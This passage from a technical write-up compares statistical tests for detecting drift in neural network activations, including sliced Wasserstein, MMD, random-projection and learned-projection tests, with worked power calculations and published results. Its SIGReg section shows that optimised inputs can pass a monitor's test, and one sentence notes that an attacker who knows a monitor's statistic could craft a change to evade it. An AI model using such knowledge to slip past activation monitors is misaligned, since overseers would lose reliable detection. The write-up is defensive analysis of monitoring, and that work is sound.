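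A test can still detect a change that leaves the averages at the chosen frequencies equal. Choi and Kim give the example of a statistic that, when nothing has changed, is usually 0 and occasionally 1/n. A change could turn it into a constant with the same average, and a test that raised an alarm for any value above 0 would detect that change every time. Their proof therefore also matches the variances and covariances of the features. In large samples, these and the averages determine the behaviour of both the statistic and its permutation threshold, so the test responds as it would if nothing had changed.

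In the one-dimensional example, the test misses the change whenever every frequency lies between −0.5 and 0.5. With a Gaussian kernel of bandwidth 6, 100 random frequencies all fall in that range about 76% of the time. At a 5% false positive rate, the power therefore cannot exceed about 28%, even with unlimited data. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov comparison of the same two distributions would find a gap of 0.25 at zero, because it uses the whole slice, which contains the characteristic function at every frequency along a line.

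Choi and Kim also prove that the test becomes consistent if the number of features grows without limit, however slowly, as the windows grow. This requires a kernel, such as the Gaussian, for which the exact MMD is zero only when the distributions are equal.

Their negative result matters less for activations because it depends on heavy tails. When data are bounded, the characteristic function is analytic, which means a power series describes it around every point. Two different analytic functions cannot agree on a set of positive probability, so one random frequency almost surely distinguishes the distributions. Cuesta-Albertos, Gamboa and Nieto-Reyes (2018), in *A random-projection based procedure to test if a stationary process is Gaussian*, use the same property to improve an older test for normality. The older test compares characteristic functions at fixed frequencies, so it can miss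 distributions that match there. Drawing the frequencies at random removes this weakness when the characteristic function is analytic.

Conversely, a fixed number of slices can fail on heavy-tailed data, as the ripple construction shows. So neither method is consistent for every pair of distributions, though both are for bounded data. The practical advantage of a slice is that the operator doesn't have to choose a bandwidth.

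### Random directions with random bins

Hinder and colleagues applied this theory to drift detectors that divide each slice into bins and compare the number of readings in each. Several earlier detectors use projections onto the coordinate axes or the principal components, the directions along which the data vary most. Hinder and colleagues show that neither choice can detect every drift, whatever the detector does with the projections afterwards. Coordinates miss changes in correlation, and principal components can miss changes along the discarded directions, where the data vary little.

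Random directions with random bins do better. A random direction almost surely gives two different slices, so their distribution functions differ at some point. Distribution functions are right-continuous, so they also differ on a short interval after that point, where a random bin boundary has a positive probability of landing. Hinder and colleagues conclude that the method detects drift, but they don't claim that its certainty approaches 100% as the data grow. Statistics that use the full slice, such as the Wasserstein distance, avoid the extra risk of a badly placed bin.

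The experiments compared several detectors on seven datasets, using 150 samples divided between the two windows. Each of 1,000 repetitions tested whether the statistic was larger for the real windows than after shuffling. For three of the datasets, the table shows the fraction of repetitions in which it was larger. Guessing would give about 0.5. Moment trees are decision trees that learn to predict when a sample arrived.

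| Dataset | Random projections | Coordinates | MMD | Moment trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating hyperplane | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.97 |
| Weather | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| SEA (synthetic) | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The results on the rotating hyperplane match the theory, since comparing coordinates did no better than guessing while random projections succeeded every time. On SEA, however, random projections did no better than guessing, even though theory guarantees that they can eventually detect the drift. The scores are somewhat optimistic because each method's settings came from an earlier run that optimised performance.

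Random projections also did poorly in high dimensions. When Hinder and colleagues added coordinates of pure noise to data on electricity prices, only the moment trees still performed adequately. The researchers suspect that random projections do poorly because they aren't adapted to the particular drift and don't use the order of samples within each window.

### How small a change can the test detect?

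Consistency describes how a test behaves for one fixed change as the amount of data grows without limit. Tran and Schreuder prove a finite-sample result for a test based on the p-th power of the sliced Wasserstein distance, estimated from L random directions. Because it is a permutation test, its false positive rate stays at or below the chosen level for any sample size.

The threshold comes from shuffling because no convenient formula gives the right one. In simulations of three unchanged distributions, with 8,000 samples per window, the statistic's range of values varied greatly from one distribution to another. A threshold calculated for normally distributed data could therefore be wrong for activations.

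For windows of n vectors, the test has the desired power if

SW_p^p ≥ C/√min(L, n).

The constant C depends on the order p, the false positive rate, the desired power, the number of shuffles and the radius D of a ball that contains all the data. With p = 1, a false positive rate of 5%, a power of 90% and 999 shuffles, their explicit formula requires a distance of about

D × (17.0/√n + 2.96/√L).

The table applies this to data in a ball of radius 1.

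| Vectors per window | Directions | Distance the test is sure to detect |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.47 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.31 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.02 |

Detection here means a power of at least 90%. With 100 directions, the smallest change that Tran and Schreuder's bound guarantees will be detected never falls below about 0.30, however much data the monitor collects. The bound covers every possible change of a given size at once, including changes that only a few directions reveal strongly. For one fixed change in bounded data, a single random direction (L = 1) is enough. It almost surely gives a positive distance, and Tran and Schreuder show that the permutation threshold shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n whatever the directions are, so the statistic eventually exceeds the threshold.

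Long vectors may also need fewer directions than Tran and Schreuder's bound requires, because the bound allows the distance along each slice to fall anywhere between 0 and its largest possible value. Xu and Huang (2022), in *Central Limit Theorem for the Sliced 1-Wasserstein Distance*, use the fact that these distances vary little between directions in high dimensions. For p = 1 and d = 4,096, their bound on the error from using L directions is at least 32 times smaller, so the same accuracy takes about a thousandth as many directions.

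Halving the smallest distance that the guarantee covers requires four times as many vectors and directions when the order p is 1. When p is 2, it requires 16 times as many, because the bound applies to the squared distance.

The guarantee also weakens in proportion to D^p. A few abnormally large activations can increase D greatly without making an ordinary drift any larger. Scaling every vector to length 1 fixes D at 1 but hides changes that affect only the vectors' lengths.

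Tran and Schreuder prove that no test can improve on the 1/√n rate in general. They consider two distributions over the same two points. One gives each point a probability of 50%, and the other gives the first point slightly more. Telling them apart is like detecting a slightly biased coin, and the smallest detectable bias shrinks like 1/√n. For example, if the first point's probability is 50% in one distribution and 50.5% in the other, no test with a 5% false positive rate can achieve more than 90% power with 10,000 samples. The sliced distance between the distributions, raised to the power p, is proportional to the bias, so its smallest detectable value shrinks at the same rate.

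The upper and lower bounds depend on n in the same way, but the constant in the lower bound falls roughly like d^(−p/2), while the constant in the upper bound doesn't contain d. Detection still gets harder as d grows, because a given shift produces a smaller sliced distance.

### Experiments with the sliced Wasserstein test

Tran and Schreuder compared their test with MMD using linear, Gaussian and Laplace kernels, and with a projected Wasserstein test that learns a three-dimensional projection from half the data. They ran each test with 200 shuffles and a 5% false positive rate, and estimated its power from 150 repetitions.

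- **Covariance shift.** The data were normal with 60 coordinates, and the standard deviation of two coordinates rose from 1 to 2.7. The learned projection had the highest power, and the sliced test was competitive with Gaussian and Laplace MMD. Linear MMD compares only means, which had not changed, and did worst.
- **Sphere against ball.** One sample came from the surface of a five-dimensional ball and the other from its whole volume. Laplace MMD did best. The sliced test clearly beat Gaussian MMD and the learned projection, even with few directions.
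- **Handwritten digits.** One sample contained only images of the digit 6, while 15% of the other were images of the digit 9. The sliced test detected the difference effectively.
- **Mean shift.** The means of two coordinates out of 60 rose by 0.6. All three versions of MMD beat the sliced test.

The first three results support Tran and Schreuder's argument that the sliced test works well on varied changes without tuning. However, Tran and Schreuder set the bandwidths of the Gaussian and Laplace kernels with a standard rule based on the median distance between points, and left out methods that combine several kernels. They therefore compared the test with default kernels, not with the best available version of MMD.

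They also measured the false positive rate by comparing pairs of unchanged windows 2,000 times, with 50 vectors of 60 coordinates in each window. The rate was 4.98% with 25 directions, 4.84% with 50 and 4.96% with 100, all close to the chosen rate of 5%.

The mean-shift result is the most worrying for monitoring, because a small shift in a few coordinates is a plausible form of drift. With 140 vectors per window, adding directions steadily increased the sliced test's power but also increased its computing time. Linear MMD suits this kind of change because it compares the means of all 60 coordinates directly.

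## How much power do random projections lose in thousands of dimensions?

Random projections lose a lot of power when a change affects only one direction or a few coordinates out of thousands. How much they lose depends on how many directions the monitor averages. In an idealised example with 4,096 coordinates, a test designed for the true direction of the mean shift needs about 16 vectors per window. Averaging over all directions takes about 460, and a single typical random direction takes about 64,000. No test can improve on 460 in this example without some information about the direction of the shift, but a monitor can avoid most of the additional loss from using a single direction by averaging over more of them.

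### Why a mean shift shrinks

Suppose the mean of the activations moves by a vector δ of length |δ|. Along a random direction θ, the mean of the slice moves by θ · δ. To find its typical size, rotate the coordinates so that δ points along the first axis. Then θ · δ is |δ| times the first coordinate of θ. The squares of the d coordinates of θ add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, 1/d. Therefore

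E[(θ · δ)²] = |δ|²/d.

With d = 4,096, the typical shift in a slice is |δ|/64, but the noise doesn't shrink. If the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, every slice also has a standard deviation of 1.

Drawing more directions doesn't help much, because the first coordinate of θ is roughly normal with a standard deviation of 1/64. Only about 0.14% of directions keep more than 5% of the shift. The best of 100 directions typically keeps about 4% of it, and the best of a million about 8%. *Understanding Learning with Sliced-Wasserstein Requires Rethinking Informative Slices* (Tran, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes most slices in high dimensions as uninformative for this reason.

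The sliced distance shrinks in the same way. Nadjahi, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Approximation of the Sliced-Wasserstein Distance Using Concentration of Random Projections*, prove that the distance of order two splits into two parts:

SW₂² = SW₂²(centred windows) + |δ|²/d.

Centring a window means subtracting its mean from every vector. If only the mean has moved, the centred windows have the same distribution, and SW₂ between the original windows is |δ|/√d.

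A test can lose power as d grows even when its rate, like the one Tran and Schreuder prove, doesn't depend on dimension. The rate applies to the sliced distance, and the same sliced distance corresponds to a larger mean shift in higher dimensions. A sliced distance of 0.1 is a mean shift of length 0.1 when d = 1, length 1 when d = 100 and length 6.4 when d = 4,096.

### An example with 4,096 coordinates

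Suppose the coordinates are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean moves by one standard deviation in a single direction. We want to find how many vectors n each window needs for a monitor with a 5% false positive rate to detect the shift 80% of the time.

If the monitor knows the direction, it can project both windows onto it and compare the two means. Each mean has variance 1/n, so their difference has variance 2/n. A two-sided test raises an alarm when the difference exceeds 1.96 standard deviations, and 80% power requires the true shift to be another 0.84 standard deviations above that. So

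1 = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.80² ≈ 16.

The shift along a typical random direction is 1/64, and the number of vectors needed grows with the inverse square of the shift. The monitor therefore needs 15.7 × 4,096, or about 64,000 vectors. For half of all random directions, it needs more than 140,000.

If the monitor averages the squared difference between the projected means over all directions, the formula above gives |D|²/d, where D is the difference between the two mean vectors. The test can therefore use |D|². *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues, 2015) gives a formula for this test's power. The calculation below uses n = 460.

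1. If nothing has changed, each of the 4,096 coordinates of D has variance 2/460. |D|² therefore averages 4,096 × 2/460 ≈ 17.8, with a standard deviation of √(8 × 4,096)/460 ≈ 0.394.
2. A test with a 5% false positive rate raises an alarm when |D|² is more than 1.645 × 0.394 ≈ 0.647 above that average.
3. The shift adds |δ|² = 1 to the average and raises the standard deviation slightly, to 0.415.
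4. The new average is (1 − 0.647)/0.415 ≈ 0.85 standard deviations above the threshold, which gives a power of 80%.

The noise contributes 17.8 to |D|², while the shift contributes only 1. The test still works because the noise contribution is a sum of 4,096 independent terms, so it varies little from one pair of windows to the next.

A monitor with L random directions falls between these extremes. If nothing has changed, the average squared difference has a standard deviation of about

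√(8 × (1/L + 1/d))/n,

while the shift adds about 1/d to it. The table gives the resulting window sizes for typical draws of the directions.

| Directions averaged | Vectors needed per window |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64,000 |
| 10 | 13,000 |
| 100 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 |
| 4,096 | 660 |
| All | 460 |

Extra directions reduce the 1/L term, so they help a lot at first and very little once L is much larger than d. This fits the gain from extra directions in Tran and Schreuder's mean-shift experiment. The 1/d term comes from the random variation of the vectors themselves, and only larger windows reduce its effect.

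Ramdas and colleagues also prove that 460 is close to the best possible. When the data are normal with equal variance in every direction, no test has higher worst-case power over all shifts of a given length. They show that MMD with a Gaussian kernel and a version of the energy distance reach the same limit, even though both can also detect changes that don't change the mean. Their proof requires a bandwidth that grows faster than the typical distance between vectors, but their experiments suggest that the usual median rule works too. The energy distance is an average over all directions, so for this kind of shift, averaging projections is not inherently worse than using a kernel.

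### Kernel tests also lose power

Kernel tests have a reputation for working well in high dimensions, partly because the error in estimating MMD doesn't depend on d. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, argue that this confuses estimation with testing. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1 and a bandwidth of √d, they find that a mean shift gives approximately

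MMD² ≈ |δ|²/(e(d + 2)),

where e ≈ 2.718. The estimation error stays the same as d grows, but the quantity to be estimated shrinks like 1/d, just as the squared sliced distance does. This is also about the best that any bandwidth can achieve. If the bandwidth is too small, MMD² shrinks exponentially. With a bandwidth of 1 and 4,096 coordinates, a shift of length 1 gives an MMD² of about 10⁻⁹⁷⁸.

Simulations can easily hide this loss if they shift every coordinate by the same amount as the dimension d increases. If each coordinate shifts by 1, the total shift has length √d, so the problem gets easier as d grows. Reddi and colleagues instead propose "fair alternatives", which keep the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions constant. This divergence measures how much evidence a sample gives, on average, for one distribution over the other. For normal data with a standard deviation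 of 1, it equals |δ|²/2, where δ is the shift, so a fair comparison keeps |δ| fixed.

In their simulations, the power of kernel tests fell as the dimension increased, for every bandwidth they tried. This happened for mean shifts in normal and Laplace data, and for a change in the variance of one coordinate. The median rule gave the highest power for mean shifts in normal data, but larger bandwidths did better for Laplace data.

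According to Ramdas and colleagues' formula, the power of the mean comparison falls steeply as the number of coordinates grows. With 100 vectors per window and a shift of length 1, it is about 96% with 64 coordinates, 68% with 256, 30% with 1,024 and 14% with 4,096.

Fair alternatives are the right way to compare power across dimensions, but the length of a real shift need not stay fixed as the dimension grows. If a change in traffic moves each of 4,096 independent coordinates by a tenth of a standard deviation, the shift has length 6.4, and a test that averages over all directions detects it with about 11 vectors per window. The loss of power is therefore mainly a problem for changes that affect a small part of the activations.

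### Changes that leave the mean alone

The sliced distance shrinks even faster with dimension when the change is in variance or correlation. If the variance of one coordinate rises from 1 to 4 and the others stay the same, the variance of a slice becomes 1 + 3θ₁², where θ₁² is typically about 1/d. The sliced distance of order two is then about 2.6/d. With 4,096 coordinates, that is 0.0006, about 25 times smaller than the 0.016 for a mean shift of one standard deviation. Reddi and colleagues find the same pattern for MMD², which shrinks like 1/d² for this change.

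Changing the correlation between two coordinates from 0 to 0.8 gave a sliced distance of 0.31 when the activation had only those two coordinates. If the activation has another 4,094 independent coordinates that don't change, the distance falls to about 0.0002.

Nadjahi and colleagues' main theorem explains why. When coordinates depend only weakly on each other, a slice is a sum of many small, nearly independent contributions, so its distribution is close to normal. For centred data, its variance is the total variance of all the coordinates divided by d. If two windows have the same mean and total variance, their slices therefore have almost the same distribution along most directions, whatever else has changed. In *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, Chakraborty and Zhang (2019) show that the energy distance also detects only differences in means and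 total variance in high dimensions. They propose distances that compare small groups of coordinates instead, and the computation required grows linearly with d.

This loss of power is consistent with the Cramér–Wold theorem, because a sliced distance can be positive but far too small to detect with a realistic amount of data. The result above also assumes weak dependence. Activations often have strong shared structure, so their slices can keep more information than that result suggests.

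### SIGReg and collapsed embeddings

The image model LeJEPA provides a practical test of how much random slices can miss. Balestriero and LeCun train it to give similar embeddings, or output vectors, to different crops of the same image. A model could meet this goal trivially by giving every image the same embedding, or make it easier to meet by using only some of the available dimensions. Researchers call this collapse. To prevent it, LeJEPA adds a penalty called SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularization), which averages the Epps–Pulley statistic over random slices of a batch of embeddings at each training step. The penalty is small when the embeddings look like samples from a normal distribution with equal variance in every direction.

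Balestriero and LeCun claim that SIGReg beats the curse of dimensionality, and give two arguments. One is a bound on how far the remaining slices can be from normal if L slices are exactly normal. This bound shrinks like L^(−2α/(d−1)), where α measures how smooth the distribution of embeddings is. They expect α to be large, but the exponent is close to zero unless α is comparable to d. With d = 4,096 and α = 10, doubling L reduces the bound by only 0.3%.

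Their other argument is more convincing. Training draws new directions at every step, so over time it covers far more of them than any single step does. In their experiments, 16 fresh directions per step easily outperformed a fixed set of thousands. They also took 100 vectors with 1,024 coordinates, arranged two of the coordinates in an X shape, and corrected the shape by gradient descent with only 10 directions per step. Both arguments concern how well the slices cover the space, not the noise from having a limited number of vectors in each batch.

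Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that this noise can hide a partial collapse. They generated batches of 256 embeddings with 64 coordinates, restricted each batch to a random r-dimensional subspace, and used gradient descent to minimize SIGReg within that subspace. A test based on SIGReg, with a 5% false positive rate, accepted every batch with r = 48 and 90% of batches with r = 32. The batches with r = 48 had lower SIGReg values than any of 1,000 genuine samples from the target distribution. Using more slices didn't help, but with 1,024 embeddings per batch the test rejected the batches with r = 48.

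To explain this, Das and Chaudhari calculate how much a collapse changes the variance of a slice. Suppose the embeddings are normal and spread evenly over r of the d dimensions, with the same total variance as before. The variance of a slice is still 1 on average, but it now differs from one direction to another. Its own variance across random directions is

2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)).

Even without a collapse, the variance of a batch of n embeddings along one direction fluctuates around 1, with a variance of about 2/n. With d = 64 and r = 48, the collapse contributes a variance of 0.0101, compared with 0.0078 from sampling noise for 256 embeddings and 0.0020 for 1,024. Neither contribution depends on the number of slices. The effect of the collapse gets weaker in high dimensions. If a model with 4,096 dimensions used only a quarter of them, the collapse and sampling noise would contribute equally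 at about 1,370 embeddings per batch.

This seems to conflict with the earlier example, in which averaging over more directions reduced the number of vectors from 64,000 to 460. The main difference is that Das and Chaudhari optimised their batches to pass the test. With the weight function in Balestriero and LeCun's code, Das and Chaudhari's formula for the expected value of SIGReg is approximately

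1.06 + 0.12 × (n − 2) × 2(d − r)/(r(d + 2)).

The 1.06 comes from sampling noise and appears in every genuine batch, while the rest comes from the collapse. An ordinary batch of 256 embeddings with r = 48 would average about 1.37, so a test could distinguish it from genuine batches by averaging enough slices to make the statistic stable. But in an optimised batch, gradient descent can arrange the embeddings to remove most of the sampling noise, leaving mainly the part due to the collapse.

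| Dimensions used (of 64) | Batch size | Part due to collapse | Test result for optimised batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 256 | 0.31 | All accepted |
| 32 | 256 | 0.94 | 90% accepted |
| 48 | 1,024 | 1.25 | Rejected |

The test accepts batches when the part of the statistic due to the collapse is below the 1.06 expected from a genuine batch. More slices make the statistic less variable, but they can't raise an optimised batch above the threshold if its average statistic is below that of genuine batches. Larger batches can, because the part due to the collapse grows with the batch size n while the sampling noise stays at 1.06.

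A monitor should usually detect ordinary drift better than these results suggest, because ordinary drift isn't optimised to pass the monitor's test. But a model trained with SIGReg has been optimised to pass that test, so SIGReg is a poor choice for monitoring it. An attacker who knew the monitor's statistic could also optimise a change to pass the test.

Statistics that use the full vectors can detect collapsed batches much more reliably. Das and Chaudhari propose comparing the directions of every pair of embeddings. In genuine batches with 64 coordinates, the squared inner product between two directions averages 1/64, or 0.0156. For 256 embeddings restricted to 48 dimensions, the average is at least 0.0170 however they are arranged. The gap is about 11 times the standard deviation of this average across genuine batches. In their experiment, a penalty based on these inner products rejected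 every collapsed batch that SIGReg had accepted.

### Uneven variance

The examples so far assume equal variance in every direction, which is unrealistic for a trained network. A common measure of unevenness is the participation ratio, also known as the effective dimension:

(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances),

where the variances are those along the principal components. It equals d if all the variances are equal and approaches 1 if a single component dominates. Das and Chaudhari measured it during training with SIGReg on a dataset of small images. It was 22.6 out of a possible 64 after 40 epochs and about 40 after 200, even though SIGReg pushes the variances to be equal. Networks trained without such a penalty are unlikely to be more even.

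Uneven variance can make detection easier. In the extreme case, all the data lie in a flat subspace with k dimensions. Tran and colleagues show that every slice is then a slice of the k-dimensional data, multiplied by the length of the part of θ that lies in the subspace, so the sliced distance in the full space equals the sliced distance within the subspace times a constant. They conclude that a suitable learning rate can make up for this constant in training. The constant doesn't affect a permutation test, because it multiplies the original and shuffled statistics equally, so the test's power depends on k instead of d. With k = 50 and equal variance within the subspace, detecting a shift of one standard deviation takes about 800 vectors along a typical random direction and about 60 when averaging over all directions.

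Tran and colleagues cite estimates that common image datasets have fewer than 50 intrinsic dimensions. But those estimates are for curved surfaces, and a flat subspace that contains a curved surface can have many more dimensions than the surface does.

In less extreme cases, the power depends on the direction the mean moves in. Suppose 64 of the 4,096 directions each have a variance of 63 and the rest each have a variance of 1, so that the 64 directions account for half of the total variance and the participation ratio is 252. Ramdas and colleagues' formula covers this case with the sum of the squared variances in place of d. The table applies it to a shift of one standard deviation, averaged over all directions. Whitening means rotating and rescaling the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction.

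| Direction of the shift | Vectors needed, raw activations | Vectors needed, whitened activations |
|---|---|---|
| High variance | 65 | 460 |
| Low variance | 3,600 | 460 |

Without whitening, the high-variance directions supply most of the noise in |D|², which makes shifts in the other directions hard to detect. Whitening makes the test equally sensitive in every direction. That helps if the important changes occur where the activations normally vary little, but it makes the test worse at detecting changes along the main directions of variation. It also amplifies directions that may contain only noise. A monitor could run both versions, with a stricter threshold for each to keep the overall false positive rate at 5%.

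Whitening also requires a good estimate of all 8.4 million distinct entries of the covariance matrix. If there are fewer vectors than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse and full whitening is impossible. An operator can collect a large trusted sample once and reuse it, but that sample should be separate from the reference window. Otherwise the whitening fits random variation in the reference window, and the two windows look different even when nothing has changed. Dividing each coordinate by its own standard deviation takes less computation and far less data. It stops a few huge coordinates from dominating the projections but leaves correlations in place.

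### Projecting before Hotelling's test

Hotelling's test is the classical way to compare two means while allowing for uneven variance and correlation. It replaces |D|² with DᵀS⁻¹D, where S is the estimated covariance matrix, which is equivalent to whitening the data first. It therefore has the same problem as whitening when d is larger than the number of vectors, and it performs poorly even when d is only slightly smaller.

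Lopes, Jacob and Wainwright (2011), in *A More Powerful Two-Sample Test in High Dimensions using Random Projection*, solve this by projecting the data onto k random directions and applying Hotelling's test to the resulting vectors. The test uses the correlations between the k projections, whereas a sliced distance treats each direction separately. For normal data, an exact formula gives the threshold, so no shuffling is needed.

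Increasing k, the number of random directions, keeps more of the shift but makes the covariance harder to estimate. Lopes and colleagues show that when all variances are equal, the best k is about half the total number of vectors in the two windows. In simulations with 200 coordinates and 50 vectors per window, this choice was also close to the best when the variances fell off steeply.

They then compare their test with one based on |D|², for shifts in a random direction. Theirs is more powerful if the total number of vectors exceeds a certain multiple of the effective dimension. That multiple is greater than 4 and rises as k approaches d. The condition is easy to meet when the variances fall steeply, because the effective dimension is then small. For example, if the variances of 4,096 coordinates are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the effective dimension is only about 48.

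In the earlier example with equal variances, projecting before Hotelling's test takes roughly 1,300 vectors per window to detect a shift of one standard deviation, and the simpler test takes 460. With the uneven variances in the table above, projecting first still takes roughly 1,300 for a shift in a low-variance direction, while the simpler test on raw activations takes 3,600. Whitening with a perfectly known covariance matrix would take 460, so an operator with a large trusted sample may do better by whitening directly. Lopes and colleagues' method makes more sense when trusted data are scarce.

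## When do learned directions or kernel tests work better?

Learned directions work better than random ones when a change affects only a few directions or coordinates and there is enough data to find them. Kernel tests work better when a small new cluster appears, if the bandwidth is close to the size of the cluster. When the mean shifts in an arbitrary direction and the variance is equal everywhere, neither does better than averaging over all directions.

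### Learning a direction without causing false alarms

The monitor learns a direction by searching for the one along which the two windows differ most. It can't then use an ordinary threshold to test the difference on the same vectors, because in thousands of dimensions some direction always separates two finite windows, even if nothing has changed.

For example, take two unchanged windows of 460 vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1. Sampling noise alone puts the two mean vectors about 4.2 apart, so the projected means are also about 4.2 apart along the learned direction that joins them. Along a direction chosen in advance, the typical gap is only 0.066. The learned direction gives a gap 64 times as large, so a test that did not account for the search would raise an alarm every time.

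Splitting the data keeps the search for a direction from biasing the test. The monitor learns the direction from one half of each window and runs a permutation test on the other half. It can also use all the vectors for both steps if it repeats the search for every shuffle. The threshold then reflects the largest separation the search finds by chance, but the computing time grows with the number of shuffles. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, prove limits on how far such maxima can move by chance and use them to bound the power of permutation tests.

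Splitting the windows can lose more power than the learned direction gains. Suppose the mean in this example moves by one standard deviation in an unknown direction, and the monitor learns the direction from the difference between the means of the first halves. With 325 vectors in each half, projecting onto the learned direction keeps only about a fifth of the shift. Reaching 80% power takes about 650 vectors per window, compared with 460 for averaging over all directions.

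Learning a direction helps when the monitor can search a smaller set of directions. If the shift affects a single coordinate, the monitor can pick the coordinate whose mean moved most in the first halves of the windows and test only that one in the second halves. This takes about 90 vectors per window. Testing all 4,096 coordinates on the full windows, with the 5% false positive rate divided equally among them, takes only about 54. The gain therefore comes from assuming that the change is sparse, and splitting the data reduces that gain.

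### Projected Wasserstein tests

Wang, Gao and Xie extend the max-sliced distance to several directions in *Two-sample Test using Projected Wasserstein Distance* (2020). Their distance is

PW = max over A of W(AᵀX, AᵀY),

where the k columns of A are perpendicular unit vectors. With k = 1, this is the max-sliced distance. With a small k, it avoids the slow convergence of the Wasserstein distance in d dimensions. They use k = 3 and set the threshold with a permutation test.

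A linear projection can't isolate a curved pattern, such as a change in how far vectors lie from some point. *Two-Sample Test with Kernel Projected Wasserstein Distance* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) therefore uses a nonlinear projection. Wang, Gao and Xie prove that the best function is a weighted sum of kernel functions centred on the training vectors, so the search only needs to find the weights. The search may stop at a local optimum. They split the data and shuffle only the projected test vectors, so the search runs once.

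Each iteration of the search still takes time proportional to k³n³, or around 27 billion operations with k = 3 and 1,000 vectors per window. That is about 33 times as many as projecting both windows onto 100 random directions with d = 4,096. Wang, Boedihardjo and Xie later proved in *Statistical and Computational Guarantees of Kernel Max-Sliced Wasserstein Distances* that the estimation error of a closely related distance doesn't depend on the number of coordinates.

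Wang and colleagues compared the linear and kernel projections with three other learned tests, including MMD with an optimised bandwidth. When the variance of three coordinates rose from 1 to 4, the two projections had the highest power, and the other tests lost power quickly as d increased. When the variance rose to 5 along three directions that were not coordinate axes, the linear projection did slightly better than the kernel one. The kernel projection generally did best when both samples were mixtures of two normal distributions. In those tests, the number of coordinates reached at least 140, and each sample typically had 200 vectors.

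They also used images of handwritten digits. One sample contained all ten digits in equal proportions. In the other, 15% of the images were additional images of the digit 1. The table shows the power of three of the tests. Each test also used a separate training sample of the same size.

| Images per test sample | Linear projection | Kernel projection | MMD, optimised bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
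| 200 | 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 300 | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

The kernel projection and MMD performed similarly, so most of the improvement over the linear projection comes from nonlinearity. A linear projection can miss a new group of similar images because the group doesn't have to stand out along any direction.

An experiment by Wang and colleagues on recorded body movements is closer to monitoring. Each of four people switched from bending to throwing at a known time, and each reading had 60 coordinates. They trained the projection on data from before the switch and compared windows of 100 readings. The average delay before an alarm was 16.5 readings for the kernel projection, 18.5 for the linear one and 44 for MMD. Four people are too few to show which projection is faster. For one person, the linear projection raised an alarm after 2 readings and the kernel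 projection after 20.

### Bootstrap thresholds and neural networks

*Two-sample distribution tests in high dimensions via max-sliced Wasserstein distance and bootstrapping* (Hu and Lin, 2025) sets the threshold for the max-sliced distance with a bootstrap, which resamples the observed vectors to estimate how much the statistic varies by chance. The method also gives simultaneous confidence intervals for the distances between chosen projections of the data, so an operator can identify which coordinates have changed without further tests. Hu and Lin prove that the test is powerful when the max-sliced distance is large enough.

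Hu and Lin (2026) present a newer test in *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests*. They argue that resampling takes too much computation and that relying on a single projection dimension can reduce power.

1. It splits each sample into two equal halves.
2. On the first halves, it searches for k directions that maximise the Wasserstein distance. A penalty favours directions that use few coordinates.
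3. It trains a small neural network on the projected vectors to give higher outputs for one sample than for the other. A limit on the network's slope stops it from exaggerating tiny differences.
4. On the second halves, it divides the difference between the average outputs by its standard error.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 for k = 1, 5 and 10 with three penalty strengths, removes the correlations between the nine results, and takes the largest absolute value.

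If nothing has changed, the nine values behave like independent standard normal numbers in large samples. The threshold for a 5% false positive rate is therefore 2.77, compared with 1.96 for a single value, and the test needs no shuffling.

Hu and Lin ran 500 repetitions with 250 vectors per sample and 60, 200 or 500 coordinates. They tested four changes:

- **Mean.** The mean of the first coordinate rose by 0.64, and the shift faded quickly across the others.
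- **Variance.** The variance of the first coordinate rose from 1 to 7.4, with a similar fade.
- **Shape.** Five coordinates changed from a mixture of two normal distributions to a single one with the same mean and variance.
- **Correlation.** The correlations between 60 coordinates changed, but each coordinate kept its own distribution.

The table gives the power of three tests. MMD used the median rule for its bandwidth, and the projected Wasserstein test used k = 3.

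| Change | Neural, d = 60 | Neural, d = 500 | MMD, d = 60 | MMD, d = 500 | Projected, d = 60 | Projected, d = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.14 |
| Variance | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Shape | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

With 500 coordinates, MMD did little better than chance on every change except the mean shift. The projected Wasserstein test also lost most of its power, so learning a direction isn't enough when there are too many possible directions to search. The neural test's penalty narrows the search to sparse directions, which suits these changes because each affects a small part of the 500 coordinates. The experiments don't show how well the neural test would detect a change spread evenly over all the coordinates. For the mean shift with 60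 coordinates, the neural test did no better than MMD.

Other learned tests gave mixed results. MMD with a kernel learned by a neural network had a power of only 0.12 for the mean shift with 500 coordinates. A kernel version of Fisher's discriminant, which learns a function that separates the samples, had a power of 0.97 for the change in shape and 0.98 for the change in correlation, but only 0.17 for the mean shift and 0.15 for the change in variance.

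The neural test controls its false positive rate only approximately. A version that limits the number of nonzero coordinates raised false alarms in 5.8% of comparisons between normal samples and 7.0% of those between non-normal samples. A permutation test on held-out data would keep the rate at 5% or below.

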